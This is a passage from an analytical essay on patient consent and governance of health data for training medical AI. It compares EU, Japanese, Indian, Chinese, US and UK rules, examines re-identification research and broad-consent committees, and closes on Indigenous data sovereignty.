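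Data altruism still depends on consent under the GDPR when the data are personal, because it is not a legal basis of its own. Christofidou and colleagues see it as a more relaxed form of consent, because a donor can support a general aim without knowing the exact studies. They think an EU-wide system could make consent for research more consistent between countries. But a donation for "the general interest" seems unlikely to satisfy the EDPB, which considers even "scientific research" too vague, so donors would still have to choose a field or an outcome.

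WHO worried in its 2021 guidance that governments could later rewrite the rules on data altruism. Someone might donate records under strict conditions and find years later that the conditions had loosened. The EU is now revising its rules, but the changes so far are administrative. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, calls three parts of the system unnecessary: national policies on altruism, a common rulebook and a European consent form. Dropping the form would remove one of the tools that could have made consent more consistent, though it would not change what existing donors agreed to.

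### Japan, India and China

Japan's general privacy law normally requires consent before an organisation acquires someone's medical history or passes it to others. The Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Law, in force since 2018, created an exception. A hospital notifies its patients and gives them a chance to refuse. It can then send a government-certified organisation the records of everyone who has not refused. That organisation combines them with records from elsewhere and anonymises them. Researchers and companies can apply to use the anonymised data.

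This law simultaneously changes the legal basis for using data, the permitted users and the duty to notify. It treats a patient's silence as permission, but only for transfers to certified bodies. Anonymisation can remove data on rare diseases and unusual test results, which researchers may need most, so a 2023 amendment also allowed certified users to work with pseudonymised data.

In January 2026, Japan's privacy regulator published a plan to relax the general privacy law as well. The plan would let organisations share personal data without consent if the recipient used the data only to produce statistics or for AI development of a similar kind. The reasoning is that a model which learns general patterns does not single anyone out. That may be true of many diagnostic models, but some models can memorise individual records, and the woman might object to a company using her mammogram even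 if nobody could identify her.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent that is free, specific, informed and limited to the data needed for a stated purpose. It exempts processing that is necessary for research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work follows government standards. Training a model on old scans could therefore be exempt, but using the model to decide a patient's treatment would not be. Where the act does not require consent, a hospital might still need it under the Indian Council of Medical Research's AI guidelines.

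If someone consented before the act applied, its transition rule lets an organisation continue to use their data until they withdraw consent. The organisation must send them a notice, as soon as reasonably practicable, that describes the data and the purpose and explains their rights. In the mammogram case, the hospital would not have to ask again for uses the woman had already agreed to, but the rule would not help the company, because she never agreed to commercial training.

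China's law still relies mainly on consent. Article 29 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive information, including health information, so a general agreement to a hospital's terms is not enough. The law also requires new consent if the purpose or method of processing changes, or if the type of information does, and it has no general exception for research.

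Tian and Ning (2026), in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*, argue that this uniform requirement does not suit medical AI, where many organisations process data for purposes that are uncertain at the start. They propose varying the form of consent according to the type of information and the risk of the use, and adding dynamic consent so that people keep some control after they first consent. They also want a dedicated law on health information because Chinese statutes do not define the term precisely.

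### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus package (William Fry, *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package*, 2026). The package would amend several digital laws and includes measures meant to make research easier.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. That date may be optimistic, because Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported in early October that the groups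 in Parliament were still far apart.

The best-known change is a proposed article stating that organisations can process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. People would have a right to object to this processing. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but that its use has been legally contested. Europe's data protection regulators consider the article unnecessary because legitimate interest can already cover some AI development, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of their opinion.

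The new article would not on its own allow developers to train AI on health data, because legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6 and the prohibition in Article 9 would still apply. The Council's June draft adds a narrow exception to Article 9 for AI. It covers sensitive data that end up in a training set even though the developer neither needed nor intended to use them and took steps to keep them out. Developers would have to remove any such data they found. If removal were impossible or took a manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because it meant rebuilding the model, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching anyone else.

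This exception might help a company whose language model learned from a website where someone had mentioned their diabetes. It would not help a company that trains a model on mammograms, because that company needs the health data and would still have to obtain explicit consent or find another exception, such as a national research law. The draft also excludes data that people supply while using an AI system, so the exception would not apply when someone describes a rash to a chatbot. Negotiators continued to work on the text after June. White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position agreed in October still includes safeguards for sensitive data in AI training.

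The definition of scientific research could affect the mammogram more. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently defines research in its binding provisions. The Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR. A project that meets it would benefit from the GDPR's presumption that research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, and might qualify for national exceptions to Article 9. The criteria in the June draft are much like the EDPB's and also leave room for commercial research.

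In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (November 2026), Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomes the idea of a definition of research. It wants the definition to depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. It mainly wants to protect basic and exploratory research, but its approach would also be safer for patients, because almost any company can say that its product is innovative, while fewer can show that their researchers work independently and open their results to criticism.

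The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have removed some pseudonymised records from the GDPR's scope. The Council rejected this change and proposed rules on pseudonymisation instead. Parliament could still disagree with the Council.

### Should laws require less consent?

The practical case for relaxing consent is strongest for old data, because hospitals have often lost touch with the patients. Consent that covers only one study also makes data much less useful for later research, a problem that Christofidou and colleagues trace through decades of publications. If a law requires new consent for every project, researchers may leave valuable records unused.

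Incomplete data can also produce worse models. In the Belgian survey, 4,918 people were eligible for an invitation to the health examination, and 1,184 took part. The DNA project could use only 981 of the participants, about a fifth of those eligible, because it needed both consent to DNA analysis and an available blood sample. If people who agree are healthier or better educated than the rest, a model trained on their data may work less well for everyone else. The problem would be smaller for scans, though, because attending an examination takes far more effort than letting a hospital reuse an existing image.

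Supporters also cite public benefit. The Council of the EU suggests in its June draft that organisations relying on legitimate interest should consider whether an AI project benefits society, for example by detecting bias. This is reasonable, but here too the organisation assesses its own project, and a patient who disagrees has to find out about the project and then object or complain.

Opponents argue that relaxing the law breaks promises. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb described the Council's position as "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. The phrase is overblown for hospital records, given the limits that Article 9 would still impose, but the complaint is serious. A patient who agreed to university research did so on the terms available at the time. If a legislature can later let companies use her data too, her hospital could not honestly have promised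 her that those terms were permanent.

Organisations with good intentions can still fail to inform patients adequately. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google DeepMind about 1.6 million patient records to develop an app that detects acute kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had not adequately informed patients about how it would use their information, as Tian and Ning recount. Many patients could reasonably have expected to be told that a technology company had their records, even if few would object to detecting kidney injuries sooner.

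Surveys give some support to a compromise. Christofidou and colleagues cite studies in which up to 98% of participants favoured broad consent for secondary use. That is the highest figure in those studies, and it supports broadening consent more than abolishing it, because people asked for broad consent can still refuse.

Some delays that researchers blame on consent also have other causes, such as the inconsistent rules and procedures that held up the Belgian team. Van Goethem and colleagues call for a unified legal framework with common standards, which a legislature could provide without taking away anyone's choice about their data.

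A legislature that relaxes consent requirements could treat old data differently depending on what patients were promised. A looser rule is easier to defend for a scan that a hospital took without mentioning research than for one it took after promising that no company would ever use it. Hospitals can also choose to keep such promises if the new law only permits a use, but not if it requires them to share the data, as the European Health Data Space Regulation will.

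## De-identified data and the limits of consent rules

Most consent rules cover only data about an identifiable person, so a hospital can take its records outside those rules by removing the identifiers, without any change in the law. De-identified data have lost their identifiers but may still be traceable to someone, while the law treats anonymised data as no longer traceable. Organisations often use the two terms interchangeably, so a patient who hears that her data are "anonymous" may have less protection than she thinks.

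For the woman's 2016 mammogram, the process might go like this:

1. The hospital deletes her name, patient number and other identifiers, including any text inside the image.
2. It checks whether the file meets the legal test for de-identified or anonymised data.
3. If the file passes, the privacy law that required her permission or another legal basis no longer applies to it.
4. Research on the file often falls outside the rules on studies of people too, so no ethics committee has to approve it or waive her consent.
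5. The company receives the file under whatever contract it negotiates with the hospital.

Removing identifiers can fail, especially in clinical notes, where a name can appear anywhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a tool trained on one collection of notes that found only 39% of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Some data cannot be de-identified. WHO's examples are voice samples and genomes, since a genome can identify someone through relatives.

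### Legal tests of identifiability

Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* describes two ways to de-identify data under HIPAA in the United States. An expert can certify that the data are de-identified, or the hospital can use the "safe harbor" method and remove 18 types of identifier, such as names and addresses. Evans explains in *Anonymous until it isn’t* that the expert must find that the risk of re-identification is very small. A hospital using safe harbor must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

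HIPAA then stops restricting the data, and the hospital can share or sell them. The Common Rule does not cover research on them either. Nobody has to notify the patient, ask for her consent or get an outside body to check the decision.

The GDPR has no such list. Its test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Deleting names is rarely enough, because the test also covers what someone could learn by combining the file with other information. The table compares three versions of the mammogram.

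| Version of the file | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Her name and patient number are attached | HIPAA applies; research normally needs her authorisation or a waiver | The GDPR applies in full |
| A code replaces them, and only the hospital has the key | Can count as de-identified, with no notice or consent | Still personal data for the hospital; for the company, it depends on whether it could realistically identify her |
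| There is no key, and nobody could realistically trace her | De-identified | Anonymised; the GDPR does not apply |

The EU's answer for the company in the middle row dates from September 2025, when the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority. The UK regulator's test also depends on what people could realistically do. Rocher and Morley explain in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the regulator treats data as personal if someone could re-identify them using public sources and standard investigative techniques.

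An Australian case shows how much can depend on the exemption. I-MED, a radiology company, gave the AI company Harrison.ai a large collection of chest X-rays, CT scans and reports to train a diagnostic model. The consultancy RSM reports that I-MED later put the number at less than 30 million. I-MED did not tell patients or ask their permission. The University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans* considers the other possible justifications and finds that patients had apparently not consented and were unlikely to have expected the disclosure.

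I-MED argued that it needed no consent because it had de-identified the data. The University of Melbourne's *Patient data and AI training the OAIC view* reports that I-MED's contract prohibited Harrison.ai from making patients identifiable or publishing the data, and required secure storage. The privacy regulator accepted that the data were no longer personal information, so patients who objected to the project had no consent right to rely on.

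Once data pass the test for de-identification, a stricter consent law makes little difference to them, and nobody has to check whether a new use fits the original permission. De-identification is therefore a convenient way for organisations to handle changes in the rules or the use, but it doesn't help a patient who changes her mind about consenting.

### How old data become traceable

Suppose a health service releases the records of one million patients, including each person's birth year (80 possibilities), sex (2) and district (500). There are 80 × 2 × 500 = 80,000 possible combinations of these details. If patients were spread evenly, 12.5 would share each combination, so someone looking for a neighbour's record would find about a dozen candidates.

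If the records also give the birthday, there are 80,000 × 365 = 29.2 million possible combinations. The chance that none of the other 999,999 patients shares a particular person's combination is (1 − 1/29,200,000)^999,999, or about 97%, so almost every patient's combination is unique. Safe harbor guards against this by removing birthdays and small districts.

A second dataset can undo that protection. Suppose the health service leaves out the birthdays, but another source reveals who had an operation that one patient in a hundred has had. If the released records include operations, a patient who had this one would share both her combination and her operation with only 0.125 other people on average. About 88% of such patients would share both with no one else. The second source therefore makes patients easier to identify without any change to the released file or the law.

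Even if only one person in a dataset has a particular combination of details, someone trying to name that person still needs to know a few facts about them or have a list of names, but those facts can be ordinary. UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, and researchers have accidentally published some of these data online. In March 2026 The Guardian tested an exposed dataset with the help of one volunteer. A reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find their hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

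### The New Zealand chest X-rays

WHO's 2026 report describes a case in which a public health service in New Zealand gave a clinical researcher access to a set of chest X-rays. A university's research ethics committee approved the work. The researcher de-identified the images, assembled a dataset and made it available to researchers worldwide on various platforms, under a data agreement. The health service's current data governance rules would not allow this.

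One project that later used the dataset, along with others, showed that individual chest X-rays could be linked. Anyone with identifiable data on the same patients could therefore have re-identified the images. The platforms were then asked to remove the data, and sharing of the original dataset was also supposed to stop. WHO does not report that anyone identified a patient, nor does it say what happened to copies that researchers had already downloaded, which a platform cannot delete.

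*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that neural networks can use biometric information in chest X-rays to tell whether two images taken years apart show the same person. Someone with a named X-ray from another hospital could compare it with every image in a public dataset. A match would attach the name to the anonymous image and to any diagnosis stored with it. RSNA's *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)* describes a model that did this matching well from image content alone. Its developers also tested it on three public datasets.

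The risk of re-identification depends heavily on the software. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five AI models that turn brain scans into lists of numbers, which researchers can share in place of the scans. On one dataset, the share of patients re-identified from these numbers ranged from about 14% with one model to 92% with another. On a second dataset, two models came close to 100%. A committee that approved the release of scans ten years ago could not have measured this risk because the models did not exist yet.

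### Tracing patients from clinical notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether a language model could help someone trace patients from notes without identifiers. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed the identifiers with a standard tool. The attack then had three steps:

1. They trained a model on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six facts: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.
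2. They used the model to predict these facts for about 17,000 patients whose notes it had not seen.
3. They searched a database of patients for people who matched the predictions, and picked one of them at random.

At best, the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient. Guessing the most common answer for each fact gave at most a 0.0091% chance, so the model made success about 37 times more likely. Among 17,000 patients, the attack would correctly identify nearly 60, but the attacker would not know which ones because more than 99% of the picks would be wrong.

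The design favoured the attacker in some ways, since the researchers had labelled notes from the same hospital to train on and assumed that the attacker had a database of every patient. But the model was small by current standards, and a real attacker could also search the web and social media to narrow down the candidates. The 0.34% is therefore a rough guide to the risk for an average patient, and probably understates it for someone with a rare disease.

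In a second test, Jiang and colleagues measured how well the model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 with the original notes and 78.4 after the tool removed the identifiers. Given only the diagnosis, it still scored 58.6. Better removal software would not solve this problem, because the medical content that makes the notes useful also carries information about who the patient is.

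### The case for de-identification

Defenders can point out that researchers have used de-identified data for years with little known harm. In March 2026 UK Biobank told its volunteers that it had approved over 20,000 scientists in 14 years and had no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. The research value is also large. Rocher and Morley, who criticise UK Biobank's handling of leaks, count more than 18,000 peer-reviewed publications based on its data.

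Identifying someone in practice also takes several steps. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer that reads a published table and finds a woman born in 1963 with a certain blood sugar level. To use this against a customer, the insurer would have to know that she took part in the study, which row was hers and that the result could reliably be attributed to her, none of which it could learn from the table alone.

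Careful preparation can lower the risk further. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* describes how the US research programme All of Us made participants' locations less precise, randomised the dates of data collection and removed public events that could identify a person. The paper concludes that the risk in properly maintained genetic databases is currently not significant, though "non-trivial".

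The record of low harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who identifies a patient has little reason to announce it. A committee that investigated a data breach for UK Biobank (2026) found "a lack of hard evidence" about the risk of re-identification and recommended commissioning research on it. The same gap seems to me to exist across the whole field, where nobody has shown that re-identification is common or looked hard enough to show that it is rare.

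### Secure environments

Many organisations no longer rely on de-identification alone. *Our health data is our wealth* describes secure processing environments, also called trusted research environments, where accredited researchers log in to analyse de-identified data and an audit trail is kept. Researchers take out only their results, ideally after someone has checked that the files contain no individual records.

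UK Biobank's experience shows why screening exported files matters. Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of its data. It then moved nearly all new work to an online platform that restricted downloads of participants' data but did not screen the files of results that researchers exported. In April 2026 it learned that sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba, had posted three listings offering participants' data. It traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

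The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that UK Biobank loosened the accepted meaning of a safe environment. Officially, "safe outputs" are results screened before release. UK Biobank used the term for reviewing researchers' publications, by which time the data may already have left the environment.

UK Biobank is developing an automated system to check files because checking every one by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It also plans to reopen in phases, with stricter vetting, monitoring and penalties, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). These measures cannot recall older downloads, and about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. AI adds a further difficulty because a trained model is itself an output and might reproduce some of the data.

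Tighter security can also backfire. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, warns that slow or awkward systems encourage researchers to make local copies and transfer files informally. A secure environment has to be convenient enough that researchers will work in it.

### Objections that do not depend on identity

Even a perfectly secure environment would protect patients only from exposure, not from uses they dislike. Inoue argues that such objections are about more than the risk of re-identification, because people give data with expectations about who will use them and why. On this view, commercial research is acceptable if it is approved and serves the public, but moving data into settings participants never expected can be wrong even if nobody is harmed.

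Withdrawals from UK Biobank suggest that some people think this way. Thirty-one participants left after reports that insurance companies were using its data, and 166 left after reports about researchers in China. By the time of the committee's report, 158 had confirmed their withdrawal over the attempted sale on Xianyu, and another 109 were undecided. These are small numbers out of 500,000 participants, and some of those who left may also have feared exposure. But the reports about who was using the data led to at least as many confirmed withdrawals as the attempted sale did.

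Those participants could leave because UK Biobank still knew which records were theirs. A hospital that plans to anonymise its scans would have to tell patients and remove the scans of those who object before it destroys the key linking scans to patients.

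## Broad consent, committees and community control

If a hospital keeps the key that links scans to patients, it usually remains bound by consent rules and must decide how to handle each request for the data. Under broad consent, committees judge each request on the patients' behalf. How well this works depends on what patients understand when they sign and what the committees check afterwards.

### What patients agree to

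*High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (Richter, Becker and colleagues, 2026) studied a broad consent form at a rheumatology clinic in Düsseldorf, Germany. The form covers Data Nexus, a European platform that combines medical records for research by universities, drug companies and device makers. Patients answer eight yes/no items, and the platform treats a blank as a no. The clinic can send the platform a patient's existing records and those from the next five years, then must ask for consent again. Researchers may use the data for up to 30 years.

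Of 390 patients who received the form between July 2023 and May 2024, 292 signed it, and one of them withdrew five months later. Among the other 291, 97% accepted the main item, which covers research by universities and companies together. The least accepted item, at 87%, let the clinic tell a patient's other doctors about the donation. About 78% agreed to all eight items.

These percentages leave out everyone who did not sign. Of all 390 patients, about 72% accepted the main item and 58% accepted everything. The people who declined mostly cited a lack of time or interest, or took the form home and never returned it. But a team member spent up to 15 minutes explaining the platform to each patient, more time than many clinics could spare, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be an upper bound.

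The study is also weaker evidence of consent to AI than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports that patients agreed to AI-based analysis, but the paper later acknowledges that the consent form does not cover AI in any depth. Patients who agreed to "medical research" may not have had a commercial diagnostic model in mind.

Interviews have found more critical views. For *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations, most of which dealt with rare or chronic diseases. Twelve of the 22 made positive comments about broad consent. Some wanted to give something back, and one representative thought it would be unethical not to collect the data.

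When the interviewees discussed details, however, most wanted to know the purpose of a study before agreeing to it, which is by definition impossible under broad consent. They also disliked giving permission that would last for decades. One representative feared that AI might be able to identify patients in five years and suggested renewing broad consent every five years, as the Düsseldorf form does. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose keeping broad consent but adding an app that tells people about studies and lets them leave individual ones.

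There were few interviews, but all the members came from two organisations that run their own patient registries. They probably trusted research more than most people do, which makes their doubts hard to dismiss. The two studies are compatible, since a patient can sign the only form on offer and still prefer a different one. High signing rates show that broad consent is workable, but they are weak evidence that patients think it is the best arrangement.

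Support also depends on who will use the data. *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance* reports on Australian interviews about a national genomics repository. About half of the people with moderate or fairly strong support for the repository accepted broad consent only conditionally, and they worried about commercial involvement. One man would refuse companies that were "profiteering" but welcome research to improve health, though a company's AI project could easily fit both descriptions.

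### How a request for training data is judged

Suppose the woman had signed a broad consent to cancer research when the hospital took her mammogram in 2016. The company now asks for 200,000 mammograms, including hers, along with each patient's later diagnoses. Its request would typically go through two committees and then a contract.

| Stage | What the hospital's side sees | What it can refuse | What it can require later |
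|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | The research plan, the consent form and the risks to patients | A project that goes beyond the consent, unless a waiver applies, or whose risks outweigh its value | Regular reports, and approval of changes to the project |
| Data access committee | Who is applying, which data they want and why, and proof of ethics approval | An unqualified applicant, a purpose outside the dataset's terms, or more data than the project needs | A new application for any new purpose |
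| Data use agreement | The company's promises on security, sharing and deletion | The transfer itself, if the company rejects the terms | Reports of breaches, deletion of the data, and compensation if the company breaks the contract |

In the mammogram case, the ethics committee would mainly ask whether "cancer research" covers developing a product for sale. The access committee might accept that it does but ask why the company needs full diagnoses when a "tumour" or "no tumour" label would be enough. The contract would then bind the company to the purpose both committees approved.

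Many academic biobanks, which store samples and related data, already work roughly this way. Biobanks in the German Biobank Alliance agreed unanimously that unrestricted transfers to industry are unacceptable. Applicants must submit a written project description to an independent ethics committee, and at almost all academic biobanks a separate "use and access committee" makes the final decision, according to the *Position Statement from the German Biobank Alliance*.

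A repository in Durham, North Carolina, that holds data on US military veterans asks applicants for proof of ethics approval and funding, and for a list of the exact variables they want. *Development of a Multi-Study Repository to Support Research on Veteran Health* describes the panel that reviews each request. The panel includes a statistician, a veteran and at least two subject experts. The veteran considers whether the research question matters to veterans and whether the researchers consulted any.

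Access decisions do not always protect patients, though. Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, publishes a list of refused requests. In one case, a team wanted data from two trials by the drug company Takeda to review treatments for fatigue in inflammatory bowel disease. The request fell outside Takeda's data-sharing policy, according to Vivli's *Reasons for denial*. Patients in those trials might well have wanted the review to go ahead. A company or hospital that controls access can refuse for its own reasons, and broad consent gives patients no way to overrule the refusal.

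### A proposed repository for AI training data

In July 2026 the US health department published two reports, neither of them official policy, on how to govern a possible public repository of AI training datasets. The repository would hold de-identified health records and synthetic data. NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) draws on 34 sources. *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) condenses the same team's findings into a shorter framework.

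The proposed repository would have two tiers. Anyone could use low-risk datasets in the open tier. For more sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases, researchers would have to apply and sign a data use agreement. A governance committee would set the rules and might review the riskiest requests itself. The committee would include technical experts, ethics specialists, data contributors and patients. Other staff would check datasets, run the secure systems and monitor users.

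NORC wants each data use agreement to cover:

- the purpose for which the researcher may use the data
- a ban on passing the data on or using them for something else without permission
- a duty to report privacy breaches and misuse, and liability for them
- a time limit, after which the researcher returns or destroys the data
- both sides' commitment to these rules and to being held accountable.

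This list leaves out the trained model. A company could delete 200,000 mammograms on schedule and continue to sell a model trained on them. It could also give the model to another company without sharing any images. An agreement for AI training would need to specify who may use the model, for what purposes, and whether the time limit applies to the model.

NORC acknowledges that nobody could directly track who uses datasets in the open tier or why. If patients had agreed only to cancer research, the repository could not enforce that limit once their records were in that tier. It would therefore make sense to put a dataset in the controlled tier whenever the original consent had limits, even if the risk of re-identification is low.

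Hospitals that contribute data would have to explain how they obtained patients' consent and told patients about secondary uses such as AI training. This is stricter than HIPAA, and many hospitals would have little to report. NORC does not set a minimum standard for the consent, so it is unclear whether the repository would turn these hospitals away or publish their answers.

### Why hospitals adopted rules on sharing with companies

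Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, gave the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides. ProPublica and The New York Times reported in 2018 that hospital insiders had helped found the company and that members of the hospital's board had invested in it. Some of the hospital's pathologists objected that a few people stood to profit from decades of their colleagues' work and patients' tissue. The hospital replied that the images were anonymous, which addressed privacy but not the pathologists' complaint about who decided and who benefited.

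The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has also shared patients' data with companies that develop AI. In 2020 the medical news outlet STAT described these deals and the concerns they raised about consent. US law allows such deals for de-identified data, so any limits have to come largely from the hospitals.

The University of Michigan set such limits in 2018. Research volunteers there can sign a separate form that allows the university to share their data and samples with outside organizations, including companies. The form states that others may profit from the data and that volunteers will not receive a share. Staff first discuss the form with each volunteer to check that they understand it. If someone declines, the university marks their data and samples as off-limits to industry but can still use them in its own research, as Gavin explains in *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient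 Data Sharing*.

By 2020 more than half of the Michigan volunteers asked had agreed. That share is lower than Düsseldorf's, although the two groups differ in many ways. The gap may be because Michigan asks about companies separately, while Düsseldorf combines them with universities in a single item. A combined question produces more usable data, but it cannot record the views of people who would have said yes to universities and no to companies.

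At the University of Michigan, a committee then reviews any transfer of individual patients' data to a company, even if the data are de-identified. It checks whether the consent form explicitly mentioned companies, whether anyone has a conflict of interest, and how the company will protect and destroy the data. The university prefers to send summaries or let the company analyse the data on the university's computers. The university's *Data & Biospecimen Sharing* bars companies from re-identifying patients, keeping the data or reselling them without written approval. The ban also covers "derivatives" of the data, which might include a trained model, but the published principles do not define the term.

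When the National Academy of Medicine published *Sharing Health Data* in 2022, the committee had refused 15 of more than 250 projects. It refused some because the original consent was inadequate and others because the company's terms were unacceptable.

A low refusal rate could mean that the committee is lenient, or that researchers know the rules and don't submit projects it would reject. The reasons for refusal are more informative. The committee applies the newer consent rules even to samples collected before them, and Gavin reports that it mainly turned down projects that needed these older samples from people who were hard to contact. In the mammogram case, it would probably refuse the company's request if the 2016 form did not mention companies, however useful the model might be.

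Michigan does allow exceptions. For a rare disease, the committee can weigh the need for new treatments against each person's right to decide whether companies get access, and the university may ask people for consent again if it can reach them. African researchers have discussed a similar problem with older genetic samples. *Webinar report* describes suggestions that ethics committees should help decide on these samples, that future consent forms should mention companies and that communities should share in the benefits.

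The rules also have a large gap because Michigan's committee does not review transfers to other universities or government agencies. If another university received the mammograms and then worked with a company, patients would depend on the contract between the two universities to keep the data from the company.

### When a use meets the terms but surprises people

UK Biobank asks volunteers for broad consent to health-related research, including research by companies. In 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance sector, although it had earlier promised publicly that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank defended the projects as health research in the public interest, which its consent allows.

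A similar dispute followed in 2024, when The Guardian reported that a US company offering to screen embryos for traits including IQ had used UK Biobank data. UK Biobank considered the work consistent with its access conditions. It had approved research on genetic risk scores, which can help doctors find people at risk of heart disease and can also help parents choose between embryos.

UK Biobank may be right about its terms in both cases. But a volunteer who gave blood in 2008 to help cure diseases could reasonably feel that choosing embryos by predicted intelligence is a different purpose. If an access committee asks only whether a project is "health-related", it can approve uses that many volunteers would reject. The committee would learn more by asking a panel of volunteers before approving a controversial project than by counting how many people withdraw afterwards.

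In *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues argue that such decisions happen because reviewers tend to rely on what they can easily verify, such as a signed form or a complete record of who handled the data, and treat it as proof that the new use is ethical. They call this the "continuity trap". Even careful reviewers acting in good faith can make this mistake, because a document can be valid without showing that the new use is ethical.

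To avoid the trap, they want reviewers to check four things separately. For the mammogram, these would be:

- **Provenance:** Can the hospital show where the image came from and what anyone has done to it?
- **Meaning:** Are the labels still accurate? A scan marked "normal" in 2016 may show early signs of a tumour that doctors found in 2018.
- **Authorisation:** Does training a commercial model fit what the woman agreed to and expected?
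- **Standing:** Can she, or patients like her, object to the use, influence it or share in its benefits?

The hospital could document the image's provenance thoroughly and still have weak authorisation for its use. More paperwork about the image's history would not fix that. The hospital would need to address the authorisation itself, for instance by notifying patients again or prohibiting commercial use.

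Adebamowo and colleagues would have committees carry out this extra check only after a major change, such as commercialisation, a transfer abroad or from a public body to a private one, or a step that is hard to reverse. A study that repeats earlier work with the same variables would not need one. When a check is due, the researchers would write a "continuity statement" of a page or two that identifies the weakest of the four areas and proposes a remedy. Reviewers could disagree with the statement, and should be suspicious if the researchers find no weakness.

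In the paper's worked example, five hospitals jointly train a model to predict when patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will get worse. The records never leave the hospitals, but other problems remain: the hospitals define sepsis differently, patients gave their data for care, and the smaller hospitals have little say over the result. The reviewers allow development to continue but don't approve full deployment. They require label checks at each hospital, a role for every hospital in running the project, and a new review before anyone sells the model.

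This approach is sensible, but nobody seems to know yet whether it would change real decisions, because the paper tests it only on hypothetical and general cases. The triggers are also so broad that almost every commercial AI project using hospital records would meet at least one, and committees that already lack time might get hundreds of statements a year.

Of the three kinds of change, committees are best at handling changes in use, if someone tells them about the change. They can also respond to new rules by applying them to old data, as Michigan does. They are much worse at noticing changes in the person. A committee that reviews 200,000 mammograms will not know that one of the women now has dementia or distrusts the company. A five-year limit like the one in Düsseldorf at least creates an occasion to ask her.

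### Harms that individual consent cannot prevent

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, mainly hoping to understand the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The consent form was broad, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration findings contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples, as The New York Times reported at the time.

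The findings on schizophrenia and inbreeding concerned the whole tribe, so a member who refused to give blood would have been just as exposed to them. AI can cause the same kind of harm on a larger scale, for instance if a model links an ethnic group or neighbourhood to a higher risk of an illness.

One response is to give the group its own representatives. Michigan's state health department created a research biobank, the BioTrust for Health, from blood spots left over from routine newborn testing. Its ethics committee concluded that donors had to consent. Because the research could also harm or benefit groups, the committee arranged to work with a community oversight board, as *IRB Review and Public Health Biobanking* describes. The committee could still assess the risks to each child, while the board considered the effects on everyone else.

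### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty goes further than an advisory board. It is the idea that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures, whoever collected the data. The best-known statement of it is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
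- **Authority to control:** They should have the power to govern it.
- **Responsibility:** People who use the data should show how this supports Indigenous peoples.
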